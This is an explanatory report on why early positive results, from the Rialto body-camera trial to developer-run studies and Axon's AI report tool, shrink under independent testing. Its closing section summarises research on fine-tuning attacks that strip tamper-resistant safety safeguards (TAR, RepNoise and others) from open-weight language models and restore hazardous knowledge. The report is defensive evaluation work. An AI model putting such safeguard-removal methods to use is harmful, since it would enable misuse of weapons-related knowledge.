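Significant results from larger trials exaggerate the effect less. In Washington, where officers used force roughly 900 times, use of force had to fall by about 21% for the result to be significant. If the true fall were 10%, a significant result would still have overstated it, but only about twofold.

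Rialto's result could have happened without extraordinary luck. If cameras reduced force there by 7%, the Campbell average, the chance that eight or fewer of the 25 incidents would happen on camera shifts was about 1 in 12. If they reduced it by 26%, the best guess after combining Rialto's result with those from other places, the chance was about 1 in 5.

Published findings are often exaggerated because researchers publish striking results and shelve dull ones. That applies less to Rialto, which was the first randomised trial of body cameras and would probably have reached a journal whatever it found. But journalists, a judge and a manufacturer then chose what to repeat. They would have had no reason to quote a near-even split of 12 to 13, and few people would now be asking why later trials differed.

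If chance alone explained the differences, small trials would scatter in both directions and large ones would cluster near the average. The ten later trials that used Rialto's design partly fit this pattern. The largest falls came from sites B and D, with 45 officers between them, while force roughly doubled at sites J and K. Sites A and E, with 1,416 officers, had ratios of 1.05 and 1.26. But the results in the Campbell review varied far more than chance would explain, so cameras probably had different effects in different places.

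### The fall in complaints came from a different comparison

Later researchers reproduced Rialto's 88% before-after fall in complaints. Ariel and colleagues compared complaints before and during the trials at seven sites, six of them new, and found a 93% fall. Neither the Rialto researchers nor later ones found a fall that large when they compared officers or shifts with cameras to those without. Most of the gap between Rialto's complaint result and later ones therefore comes from comparing a before-after figure with controlled ones. This does not explain why the before-after figures were so large.

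One common reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. A department that buys cameras after a terrible year will probably have a better year next, even if the cameras have no effect. If a department averages 25 complaints a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about five, so a bad year might bring 35. A return to 25 the next year could then look as if the cameras had cut complaints by 29%.

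Regression to the mean does not explain Rialto's figures, because the year before the trial was the best of the previous three. There were 36 complaints in 2009, 51 in 2010 and 24 in 2011, while use-of-force incidents fell from 70 to 65 to 60. Complaints then fell to three during the trial, which is too large a drop to be ordinary luck. If the researchers had compared the trial with 2010 instead of 2011, the drop would have been 94%.

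The change of police chief is a better candidate explanation. Farrar took over in 2011, after several years of scandal in which the city council had tried to disband the department. The cameras were one of several reforms he made. Reforms that began before the trial could have reduced complaints on every shift, with or without cameras.

The timing of the complaints complicates this explanation. All three concerned incidents in August and September, so there were none from the first five and a half months of the trial, compared with about 11 at the previous year's rate. Better supervision and training usually work more gradually. The cameras could explain a sudden stop, but so could a change in what the department logged as a complaint, and the totals can't show which was responsible.

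### Did cameras change officers who weren't wearing them?

Rialto's researchers argued that spillover had hidden part of the benefit, since every officer worked both kinds of shift.

In the seven-site study, Ariel and colleagues extended this into a theory they called "contagious accountability", in which cameras change the behaviour of a whole department, including officers who never wear one. They reasoned that the effect must come mainly from officers changing their behaviour, because a citizen stopped on a control shift had no camera to react to. They suggested that a department could get the same fall in complaints at half the cost by using cameras on only half its shifts.

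Some spillover is likely, but it is a poor explanation for the gap in force results between Rialto and the later trials. Spillover shrinks the measured difference between shifts with and without cameras. Rialto's design allowed about as much spillover as a trial can, yet the trial found a large difference. The ten later trials used the same design and found no difference on average, so spillover could explain the gap only if more of it occurred in those trials.

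Ariel and colleagues argue that spillover is worse in trials like Washington's, where some officers get cameras and others don't. They point out that most incidents that lead to complaints involve backup, so officers from both groups end up at the same scene.

Yokum and colleagues report that in Washington, only officers without cameras attended about a third of calls, only officers with cameras attended another third, and both groups attended the rest. Officers without cameras therefore had a colleague's camera present at about half the calls they attended.

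Suppose a camera affects everyone at the scene equally and multiplies the rate of force by r. The camera group's rate is then r, and the control group's is halfway between r and 1. The trial would measure

r ÷ ((1 + r)/2)

Washington's data rule out a measured ratio below about 0.88, or a fall of more than about 12%. With this kind of spillover, a measured ratio of 0.88 corresponds to an r of 0.79, so the trial could have missed a true fall of up to about 21%, rather than 12%.

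The trial would still have detected a halving in use of force unless a colleague's camera was present at about 86% of the incidents in which control officers used force. Violent calls attract backup, so the share may well be above half, but 86% would be surprising.

The calculation does not cover habits that spread through the whole department. If such habits had spread in Washington, use of force and complaints would then have fallen in both groups. Yokum and colleagues compared the trends before and after the cameras arrived and saw no change in either group.

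The charts in their appendix show no drop in complaints shared by both groups, which is evidence against a large spillover effect. A 90% fall would be obvious in such a chart, though a 10% fall would be easy to miss. The statistical comparison printed with the charts found no significant difference between the groups in the 90 days before or after the cameras arrived, but this doesn't rule out spillover, because complete spillover would produce the same result.

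Comparisons of whole areas or departments are less prone to spillover, because officers in different places seldom work together. Braga, Barao and colleagues (2020), who set out to test for spillover directly, noted that few studies had done so. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution quoted, Kim gave spillover within departments as a reason for comparing adoption dates across more than 1,000 departments.

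If spillover had been masking large benefits, these designs should show them. Kim found a 20% fall in all recorded force in New Jersey. But New York's trial, which assigned cameras by precinct, found 2% more force, with a wide interval, and a 21% fall in complaints, only slightly larger than the average. London's trial, which assigned them by team, found no significant fall in total complaints. Spillover may be masking a modest benefit, but there is little sign of a large one.

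### Did officers follow the recording rule?

In *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (2016), Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, who ran the ten trials, proposed another explanation for the mixed results. They sorted the sites by whether officers had followed the rules, which were to film their encounters on camera shifts and carry no camera on control shifts.

The researchers counted a site as breaking the rules if the police force said it had let officers decide when to record. They also checked the cameras' data. A control shift with even one minute of footage counted as a breach. So did a camera shift with no footage, since an officer was bound to meet somebody during the shift.

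The table groups the raw counts for the ten sites in the same way and adds intervals from the rough formula.

| What officers did | Sites | Force, camera shifts | Force, control shifts | Ratio (95% interval) | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on both kinds of shift | B, D, H | 76 | 140 | 0.54 (0.41 to 0.72) | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, carried no cameras on control shifts | I, J, K | 123 | 72 | 1.71 (1.28 to 2.28) | 71% higher |
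| Broke the rules on both kinds of shift | A, C, E, F | 586 | 549 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.20) | No difference |

The published fall of 37% is smaller than the counts suggest, perhaps because the researchers analysed force per arrest. Their main analysis expressed the effect in standard deviations, which makes it hard to compare across trials. In simulated data, Lum and colleagues found that the same effect came out as −0.23, −0.54 or −1.45 depending on whether they counted incidents by day, week or month.

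The three sites that followed the rules had the three lowest ratios. If following the rules were unrelated to the results, this would happen by chance 1 time in 120. Sites B and D are almost certainly one police force, since the complaints study reports a single site with their combined shifts and hours. Counting them once raises the chance to 1 in 36, which is still low.

Ariel and colleagues say they planned the analysis and set the criteria in advance. That makes it more credible than a pattern found by trying many groupings. But they did not have the information on discretion when they published the main results, so they knew how each site had turned out before they finished sorting the sites. Some of the sorting relied on what police forces told them or on reading daily logs, which left room for judgement. The article also lists four sites in the middle group in its abstract but three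 in its text.

The larger problem is that sites were not randomly assigned to follow the rules. Shifts within each site were randomly assigned cameras, so the fall at B, D and H is evidence that cameras reduced the use of force there. But a police force whose officers follow a recording rule may also supervise them more closely, or its officers may have wanted the cameras. Either could also explain why it did better than other police forces. So the analysis cannot show that a police force that lets officers choose when to record would see the same 37% fall if it ended that choice.

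The 71% rise is harder to explain than the fall. The trial counted all force on a shift, filmed or not, so the rise can't be explained by officers filming violent encounters and skipping calm ones alone. Ariel and colleagues said the cause was unclear, but speculated that officers were switching cameras on when an encounter was already turning hostile, and that this made the other person angrier. Officers who had filmed a struggle may also have been more careful to report it.

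Other trials don't support the theory. If following the rules cuts force by 37%, force should have fallen sharply in Washington, where Yokum and colleagues found that recording was close to what the rules required. Yet their data rule out a fall of more than about 12%. Under the theory, force should also rise when officers choose when to record, but in Las Vegas, camera officers at first recorded only about half of what they should have, and their use of force fell.

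The Campbell review gave the theory some support. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the review found that limiting officers' discretion over recording may reduce force. But Lum's *The Impact of Body-Worn Cameras on Officer and Citizen Behaviors* lists discretion as one of eight characteristics the reviewers examined, along with others such as research design, year of adoption and type of agency. With eight independent tests, there is about a 1 in 3 chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A trial that randomly assigned teams to strict or loose recording rules would be a much better test.

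The sorting also casts doubt on the 93% fall in complaints. It covered six of the seven sites in that study, with B and D combined. Complaints fell by 94%, from 1,471 to an annual rate of 91, at the sites where officers broke the rules (A, C, E and K). They fell by 57%, from 44 to 19, at the sites where officers followed the rules (B and H).

If filming had caused the fall in complaints, one would expect a larger fall at the sites that followed the rules, not a smaller one. This comparison is rough because those sites had few complaints to begin with. Still, a difference in how the forces counted complaints explains the pattern at least as well as contagious accountability does.

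### Did Rialto have more room to improve?

Cameras may do more good in some departments than in others. White, who wrote the early review for the Justice Department, later argued that much depends on a department's condition when it adopts cameras. A department that has already reformed has much less unnecessary force to eliminate than a badly run one.

The best-known trials fit this argument well. Rialto had come through years of scandal. Las Vegas and Spokane had taken part in a federal reform programme before they got cameras, and White considered their improvements smaller. Washington and Los Angeles had spent years under federal oversight that aimed to correct unconstitutional policing, including excessive force. Neither use of force nor complaints fell in either city after cameras arrived.

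The argument is plausible, but White made it after the results were known, and many explanations can fit results from a handful of departments. Spokane's trial was too small to show whether cameras had any effect. Because of Rialto's history, there was more misconduct for cameras to prevent, but a new chief also had reasons to make other changes that could have reduced complaints without cameras.

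Washington's seven police districts provide a partial test, because they started with very different levels of force and complaints. If room to improve determined the effect of cameras, the districts with the most force should have had the largest reductions. Yokum and colleagues found small, statistically insignificant effects in all seven. But the districts shared the same leadership and history of reform, so even the worst of them may have had less room to improve than Rialto.

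The ten-trial data look more favourable, but the test is biased. Sites B and D had the largest falls in force, and their officers used force more than twice each on control shifts, compared with about 0.1 times each at site E. However, extra incidents that occur by chance on control shifts make a site look more violent to begin with and also make the cameras look more effective. Site F had the highest rate, about three incidents per officer, and its counts with and without cameras were identical.

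*Body Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* and Kim both found that killings by police fell where they had been common, which is the better evidence. Neither study shows that the same pattern holds for the less serious force that makes up most of the trial data.

A department may also have less room to improve because other people are already filming its officers. Yokum and colleagues considered whether phones and security cameras could explain why body cameras had no effect in Washington. They looked separately at force used at night, when fewer other cameras would be recording, and again found no effect. This analysis was not planned in advance, but it does not support that explanation.

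### Did cameras change what officers reported?

If cameras made officers report more of the force they used, the official count could hide a large fall in the use of force. For example, officers without cameras might use force 100 times and report 50 of those incidents, a rate in line with the estimate that Rialto's researchers cited. If cameras cut the number of incidents to 50 and officers reported all of them, the count would still be 50, and a trial would find no effect.

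That is an extreme case. Officers would have to go from reporting half of all incidents to reporting every one, and the increase in reporting would have to almost exactly cancel the fall in force. This would also have to happen in Washington but not in Rialto, where cameras gave officers much the same reason to report.

Officers wearing cameras may report minor force that they could once have ignored, but this might have happened less in Rialto. The trial there counted only force such as Tasers and batons, which is hard to leave out of a report. The ten later trials counted any physical restraint beyond handcuffing, so they included more minor incidents. If this difference matters, measures limited to more serious force should show larger falls. Kim's New Jersey figures fit that prediction. Force that caused injury fell by 42%, while all recorded force fell by 20%.

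Washington's figures do not fit the explanation that reporting improved. Yokum and colleagues wrote in their appendix that better reporting might appear as fewer reports of serious force and more of minor force. Reports of both rose slightly, and neither rise was statistically significant. Serious force was so rare that a real fall could have gone undetected.

Complaints also have a reporting problem. Lum and colleagues note that people may drop them after seeing the video. This may be why the evidence is stronger for a fall in complaints than for a fall in force, but the trials cannot confirm it. To test it, someone would have to watch encounters with and without cameras and judge the officers' conduct directly.

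### Which explanations have the most support?

| Explanation | Support as a reason for the gap | Could a careful reader see the problem in the Rialto article? |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison of complaints had no control group | Very strong | Yes |
| Chance in a small trial exaggerated the fall in force | Strong | Yes |
| Cameras work better in some departments | Strong evidence of differences, weak evidence about their causes | Partly |
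| Officers elsewhere chose when to record | Suggestive, but Washington and Las Vegas contradict it | Partly |
| Cameras led officers to report more force | Weak, and hard to test | Yes, but not its size |
| Spillover hid the benefit in later trials | Very weak | Yes, but not its size |

Chance and real differences between departments probably both contributed to the gap in use-of-force results. The published fall in Rialto was 52%, the best estimate after allowing for chance is 26%, and the average fall elsewhere is 7%. On those figures, chance accounts for somewhat more than half the gap between Rialto and elsewhere, and something particular to Rialto accounts for the rest. This split is very uncertain because the 26% estimate is.

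The evidence for the two best-supported explanations was already in the Rialto article. It reported the number of incidents and an interval consistent with no effect, and it stated that the fall in complaints came from comparing one year with another.

Only later trials could show how much results vary between departments. The Rialto researchers said they did not know how consistently officers had followed the recording rule, and one trial could not show whether that mattered. The 54% threshold, however, depends only on the 25 incidents, so anyone could have calculated it when Rialto's chief released his results in 2013, before most large departments had committed to cameras.

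## Do people who test their own programmes report larger effects?

Rialto's police chief ran the trial that made body cameras famous, so his involvement is an obvious possible explanation for why the results looked so good. We can't tell from the camera trials alone, because there are few of them and they differ in many other ways. But researchers in crime prevention, education and medicine have compared results across hundreds of studies, and people who test their own programmes usually report better results than outside evaluators do.

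### Counts from three fields

By 2005, 12 meta-analyses in crime prevention had checked whether effects were larger when evaluators were involved in running the programme, and 11 found that they were. Across 300 randomised trials of programmes meant to keep individuals from crime, evaluators with a lot of influence over how a programme ran also reported consistently and substantially larger effects than other evaluators.

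*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies in the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of more rigorous education studies, created to help schools choose programmes. Within the same programme, studies that the developer had run or paid for found average effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. If a developer reports that pupils gained 17 points, an independent evaluator would typically find about 10.

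An earlier draft covered 96 independent studies and 73 developer studies, but only 18 programmes had both kinds and could be used for the comparison within programmes, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. In the draft, the gap for those programmes was 80%, close to the published figure.

Medicine has the most data. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers on whether trials of drugs and devices favour the companies that sponsor them. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored trials reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other trials (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 in every 100 independent trials favoured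 a product, about 76 in 100 sponsored trials would. This ratio measures how often results were favourable, not how large the effects were, so it isn't comparable with the 1.7 from education.

The reviewers also looked for flaws that might explain the difference, such as poor randomisation or selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored trials were no more likely to have these flaws, and they more often properly concealed who was getting which treatment. A reader using the usual checklist would therefore have found nothing wrong.

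A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023), examined 600 highly cited trials. Of the 303 funded by industry alone, 92.1% reached conclusions favouring the sponsor, compared with 80.2% of the 106 that combined industry money with other funding. This is weak evidence of bias, since successful trials attract more citations and companies try to drop poor drugs before paying for a large trial.

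Their figures on openness are more useful. Trials funded only by industry more often had a published full protocol than the others (91.8% against 72.1%), but data were available for only one of the 303 trials. Outsiders could usually read a company's plan for a trial, but could hardly ever check the result against the data.

### Early results and small studies

Who runs a study is only one warning sign. Ioannidis (2005) compared 49 highly cited clinical studies with later studies that were at least comparable in size and design. Of the 45 that had claimed a treatment worked, later research contradicted seven, found weaker effects for seven and confirmed 20. The other 11 remained largely unchallenged. So 20 of the 34 retested claims held up, or 59%, close to the 55% for claims in the social and behavioural sciences.

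Five of the six non-randomised studies turned out to be wrong or exaggerated, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. Those nine trials were smaller than the other randomised trials. Rialto's two headline figures had the same weaknesses, since the one for complaints was not randomised and the one for force came from a small trial.

*Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (Best Evidence Encyclopedia, 2021) collects several analyses of how study size affects results in education research. In one, Cheung and Slavin examined 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes and found effects roughly twice as large in small studies as in large ones. Effects were also about twice as large when the experimenters had written the test. The two factors probably overlap, because small teams are more likely to write their own tests, so effects in small studies with experimenter-written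 tests are not necessarily four times as large.

Slavin and Smith analysed 185 studies of maths programmes. Reported effects differed much more between small and large studies than between randomised studies and those that matched similar pupils. Randomisation removes one source of error, but a reader who checks only for randomisation may miss a larger one related to study size.

Chance and selective publication account for part of the small-study effect, but researchers may also deliver the programme unusually well in small studies. A team working with three schools can visit each one every week, which it can't do with three hundred. Neitzel and colleagues considered this explanation alongside publication bias, programme strength and study rigour, and concluded that together these did not explain the whole effect.

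The places that test a programme first may also be unusual. Sherman and Strang (2009), in *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments*, suggest that developers may prefer sites where they can tell beforehand that the local partners are competent. If so, the first results will be accurate for those sites but too optimistic for later ones. Rialto had a committed chief, and a department that buys the same cameras because of public pressure may not.

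### Bias or better delivery?

In *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials* (2009), the criminologist Manuel Eisner considered two explanations for the developers' larger effects. The "cynical" view is that developers' money, reputation or convictions bias how they run, analyse and report their studies. The "high fidelity" view is that programmes really do work better in their developers' trials, because developers know how to deliver them properly. Eisner argued that nobody could yet rule out a substantial bias, though he did not claim to have proved the cynical view.

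Sherman and Strang replied that independent evaluators can be biased against a programme. They may want to discredit a popular one, or may expect a negative finding to attract more attention. Their example was a 1970s experiment in Kansas City, in which independent evaluators varied the amount of police patrol across 15 areas. The differences in robbery were large but not statistically significant. The evaluators reported that patrol had no effect, which misled the field for almost two decades. A later trial with 110 crime hot spots found that patrol did have an effect. Sherman co-wrote the later trial, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is right that a null result from a small trial can mislead as badly as a positive one.

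They also offered a counterexample from their own work on restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims to discuss the harm done. In the four Canberra trials they analysed themselves, the average effect on reconvictions over two years was zero (interval −0.16 to 0.16 standard deviations). In eight trials that other people analysed, reconvictions fell by 0.19 standard deviations (−0.29 to −0.09).

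This shows that developers sometimes report worse results than outsiders, but little more. The gap between the two averages is only borderline statistically significant. The programmes also differed. Canberra mostly used the meetings in place of prosecution, and its police leadership changed repeatedly. It is also debatable whether Sherman and Strang count as developers, because they had described themselves as independent evaluators while the Canberra trials were running.

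Their account of the British trials shows how hard it is to keep the roles of developer and evaluator apart. When the independent evaluator circulated a draft report, Sherman objected that it counted how many people had reoffended rather than how often. He suggested adding a combined analysis of the number of reconvictions. She did, and it showed a statistically significant fall of 27%, which made the programme look successful. His suggestion may have been an improvement, but he, as the programme's developer, made it after seeing a draft of the results. The positive average across the eight trials doesn't depend on this analysis alone, because a trial in Indianapolis that Sherman had handed over to others carries about half the weight in that average and found much the same effect.

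One way to help separate bias from better delivery would be to check whether effects grow as delivery improves in trials that the developer does not run. Across more than 500 studies of prevention programmes, well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as poorly delivered ones. A difference that large would be enough to account for the whole gap that Wolf and colleagues found.

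Independent evaluations of two American prevention programmes point in opposite directions on this test. Evaluators of Project ALERT, which teaches schoolchildren to avoid drugs, first found no effect, but later found that it affected cigarette and marijuana use in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. That supports the high-fidelity view, although researchers who search for subgroups after a null result will often find one that shows an effect. Evaluators of Reconnecting Youth, a programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use, found that it increased harmful behaviour. The harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely, so poor delivery can't explain it.

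Drug trials allow a cleaner test because a tablet contains the same dose whoever pays for the trial, so the sponsor has little room to deliver it better. Sponsored trials still report more favourable results. Companies might achieve this without distorting data, for instance by comparing their drug with a weak rival or by funding only trials they expect to succeed. But Cochrane also found that conclusions agreed less well with results in sponsored trials (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Better delivery could improve a trial's results, but it would not explain this weaker agreement.

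The finding about home-made tests is useful because researchers can compare two measures of the same programme, with identical quality of delivery. EdCentral, a site that summarises education research, describes a later review that sorted 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies by who created the measure. Measures made by a study's own researchers or the programme's developer again tended to show substantially larger effects. Neither of Eisner's explanations fits this perfectly. Pupils may really have learned what the programme taught, and the developer may have measured it honestly, but the gain does not carry over to a test that somebody else wrote.

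Wolf and colleagues found signs that developers were more likely than independent researchers to withhold disappointing results, which is further evidence of bias. A government or foundation that funds a study usually expects a report whatever the result, whereas a company can call a failed trial a pilot and leave it unpublished. Wolf also told The Hechinger Report about a developer's study that dropped some pupils from the programme group after randomisation. Public registers of planned studies would make both practices easier to spot.

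A buyer often doesn't need to know whether developers report larger effects because they exaggerate or because they deliver the programme better than anyone else can. Either way, a buyer who won't have the developers on site should expect a smaller effect than they report. The explanation matters more when deciding how to respond to the gap, because training and support can improve delivery but can't correct a biased estimate.

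### A claim about AI and police reports

Axon, which supplied Rialto's cameras, also sells Draft One, an AI tool that turns body camera audio into a draft police report. Axon's publicity quoted an officer from a department testing the tool, who said it had cut the time spent on reports by 82%. The figure came from officers' own estimates in Fort Collins, Colorado, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. The public broadcaster KQED reported that officers in the same department averaged eight minutes per report with the tool and 23 without it, a fall of 65%.

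*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of the tool, run with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual, and published their analysis plan in advance. The records system logged when officers opened and submitted each of 755 reports. The table shows the main estimates, with intervals calculated from the researchers' published standard errors.

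| Analysis | Without AI | Change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, as planned | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 minutes |
| All reports, on a logarithmic scale | 43 minutes | −2% | −20% to +20% |
| Reports that took under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 minutes |
| Reports that took under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 minutes |

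The planned analysis is almost useless by itself. Adams and colleagues calculated that their trial could detect a saving of ten minutes, assuming that report times had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. The actual figure was about 519, presumably because officers left some reports open for hours or days. With that much variation, the saving had to be about 111 minutes for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and 111 minutes was the average time in the control group.

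The logarithmic analysis is much more informative because a few very large values can't dominate it. It rules out a saving of even 25%, let alone one close to 82%. The researchers added it after making their plan, but it is a standard way to handle data like these, and the other versions give similar results. The last two rows need more caution because they exclude reports based on how long they took, which the tool might change.

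Adams and colleagues went too far when they concluded that departments should expect no time savings. A 10% saving is well within the range that fits the logarithmic analysis, and it might be worth paying for. They also measured time spent on the whole report, including the forms officers fill in for each witness and piece of evidence, which Draft One does not complete. The tool could therefore make writing the narrative much faster and still make little difference to the total time. If so, the advertised figure would mislead departments hoping to free up officers' time, but the faster narrative would help explain why officers liked the tool.

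Proof News reports that officers in the trial strongly believed the tool made them more efficient. In a survey afterwards, 48% of those who had used it said it saved them time. Matthew Barter, the Manchester police lieutenant who co-wrote the study, thought it felt faster to them because writing with the tool took less mental effort. If he is right, a company could collect sincere testimonials from any number of departments and still be wrong about whether its tool saves time.

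Axon told Proof News that its figures reflected the experience of many agencies, and that the tool had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes per report. That figure depends on an estimate of how long the same reports would have taken without the tool, which a control group is designed to provide.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because they did not see the significant savings they had hoped for, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The ACLU, which opposes the technology, describes a later study by Adams and others in which 92 experienced police supervisors rated reports without knowing which ones officers had drafted with the tool. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy (p = 0.038). Accuracy was one of five qualities rated, so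 that result could easily be chance and needs to be replicated.

Adams and colleagues compared their own result with early findings about body cameras, which they noted had not held up consistently elsewhere. They called for trials of the AI tool in other departments. Without waiting for those trials, Rialto's city council unanimously approved a $14.3 million contract for a package of AI technology that includes report writing.

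### Do body cameras fit the pattern?

Rialto was a small, early study with an insider in charge and a large effect, so it fits the pattern well, but the other camera studies fit it poorly. City and police employees worked on the Washington study, which had a null result, while outside evaluators found benefits in Las Vegas. Rialto's lead author also led the ten-trial study, which was the first large study to find no average fall in force. The Campbell review found no sign that the Cambridge team reported unusually large benefits.

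However, none of these insiders had invented the cameras or made money from selling them. The camera trials show that people can report disappointing results about a policy their own employer has adopted. They are weak evidence of what manufacturers would report, and Axon's claim for Draft One is a reason to be wary of manufacturers' reports.

Study size explains more of the camera results than affiliation does. The clearest comparison is between Rialto and the ten later trials, because Ariel led both studies and they used the same design. Use of force was 52% lower on camera shifts in Rialto, based on 25 incidents, and 3% higher in the later trials, based on 1,546. A change of evaluator therefore cannot explain the difference, though the change of cities could also have contributed.

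The choice of comparison mattered even more for complaints. In the same researchers' seven-site study, complaints fell 93% compared with the period before the trial, but did not differ significantly between shifts with and without cameras. Any loyalty the researchers felt to the cameras was the same in both calculations, so it can't explain the difference.

The influence of the Washington researchers' published plan is harder to judge. A plan would not have changed Rialto's headline result, because force fell by roughly half under every method. A plan matters more when researchers have many outcomes to choose from, as in London, where the evaluators led their summary with allegations instead of total complaints.

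## What happened when outsiders retested published AI safety measures?

Researchers need another police force and about a year to repeat a body camera trial. They can usually repeat a test of an AI safety measure much faster, because many inventors publish the protected model and the code for testing it. An outsider can check the original figures on the original model, then change one part of the test at a time.

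According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), independent replications are uncommon in AI research, and researchers have little incentive to challenge published results.

Most of the retests discussed here concern open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, and this usually undoes ordinary safety training. The developer can't take the copies back, so several teams have tried to build safeguards that remain effective after further training.

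### Two safeguards meant to survive further training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first suppressed a model's knowledge of subjects related to weapons. Then, in each of 750 rounds, they simulated attacks that used short bursts of fine-tuning to restore that knowledge, and adjusted the model so that the same attacks would restore less of it. They also trained the model to keep its other abilities.

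They measured the result with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for the hazardous details. On the biosecurity questions, the unprotected model scored 70.5% and the TAR model scored 24.0%, about what guessing would give (25%).

Tamirisa and colleagues then fine-tuned the TAR model in up to 28 ways, for as many as 5,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights). Its average score rose only to 31.3% in one of the paper's tables and 35.2% in another, while models with other safeguards ended between 57% and 66%. The researchers disclosed that TAR lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67% to 55% and resisted some kinds of fine-tuning less well than others.

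RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and others published the same year, is designed to turn a model's internal representation of harmful questions and answers into random noise. The protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a team from Princeton and Google, retested both methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models and code that the inventors had released.

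The original test of the RepNoise safeguard had no randomness, so it gave the same number every time, and Qi and colleagues reproduced it. They then ran each test five times with the randomness that fine-tuning normally has. The published figures were within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three settings, the worst run left the model about as harmful as one with no safeguard.

The TAR results followed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original tests five times each, and the published scores fell within the range of their results. But the worst run in every test scored above 60%, so the model had regained at least three quarters of the score that TAR had removed.

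Both original results were therefore reproducible, but they did not show that the safeguards were durable. Suppose a safeguard holds in four attempts out of five. Someone who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of removing it at least once, and one success is enough, because the unprotected copy can then circulate. For body cameras, by contrast, the average effect is the right thing to measure, because a police chief cares about the total number of incidents in a year.

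Tamirisa and colleagues' headline figure also averaged over different kinds of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues pointed out that 20 of the 28 fine-tuning attempts were variations on one approach, and that only two were of a kind that had largely removed the safeguard in the original tests. If 26 attempts leave the score at 25% and two restore it to 70%, the average is 28%, which makes the safeguard look almost completely successful.

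In the retest, Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. They used seven tests of ability and two of harmful behaviour, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had checked the model's other knowledge with one broad benchmark.

| Test | Unprotected model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
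| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The model's general knowledge scores matched those Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but it had almost lost the ability to do school mathematics. It also answered other kinds of harmful requests more often, perhaps because the new training had partly erased its earlier training. A developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have thought the safeguard just lowered scores by about ten points.

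The inventors of both methods confirmed that Qi and colleagues had implemented them correctly. Qi and colleagues mostly tested a second TAR model, at the TAR team's request. The team had released it after finding that biology text had contaminated the material meant to preserve the first model's other knowledge.

The first TAR model scored at the level of guessing on the official version of the quiz, but above 45% on a different version. The second model didn't have this weakness, but it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?".

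Qi and colleagues also found evidence that neither method had removed the knowledge it targeted. They still described both as early progress, and said such safeguards might make attacks harder in some cases.

### Ten defences on a common test

A retest of two methods can't show whether the others are any better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on ten defences. They used models the inventors had released, versions they built themselves, or both. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1. For each kind of attack, they tried about 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its general ability.

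None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks. After malicious fine-tuning, an unprotected version of Meta's Llama 3 model averaged 0.85. Four of the defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) came within 0.04 of the unprotected score on the two models that had already received safety training. Keeping the worst of 40 results makes any defence look weaker than averaging them would, but the researchers treated the unprotected models the same way, so the comparison is fair.

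TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of three models and had no effect on the other two. This contradicts the original findings less than it seems to, because Hossain and colleagues tested whether models still refuse harmful requests, while the main claim for TAR was that it suppresses knowledge. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a modest benefit, with attacks succeeding 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit on the one model where TAR had an effect.

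Some defences did better against a weaker attack, which used less fine-tuning and much less harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such a defence could still be useful if the main worry is ordinary users weakening a model's safety training by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues say that defences against misuse prompts, which try to get harmful answers without changing the model, have also helped but have not proved fully robust.

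The people who tested these defences were not all outsiders. Stephen Casper of MIT, who co-wrote *TamperBench*, had helped to develop one of the ten. His involvement makes that defence's poor result more credible, just as the null result on body cameras is more credible because it came from Washington's own employees.

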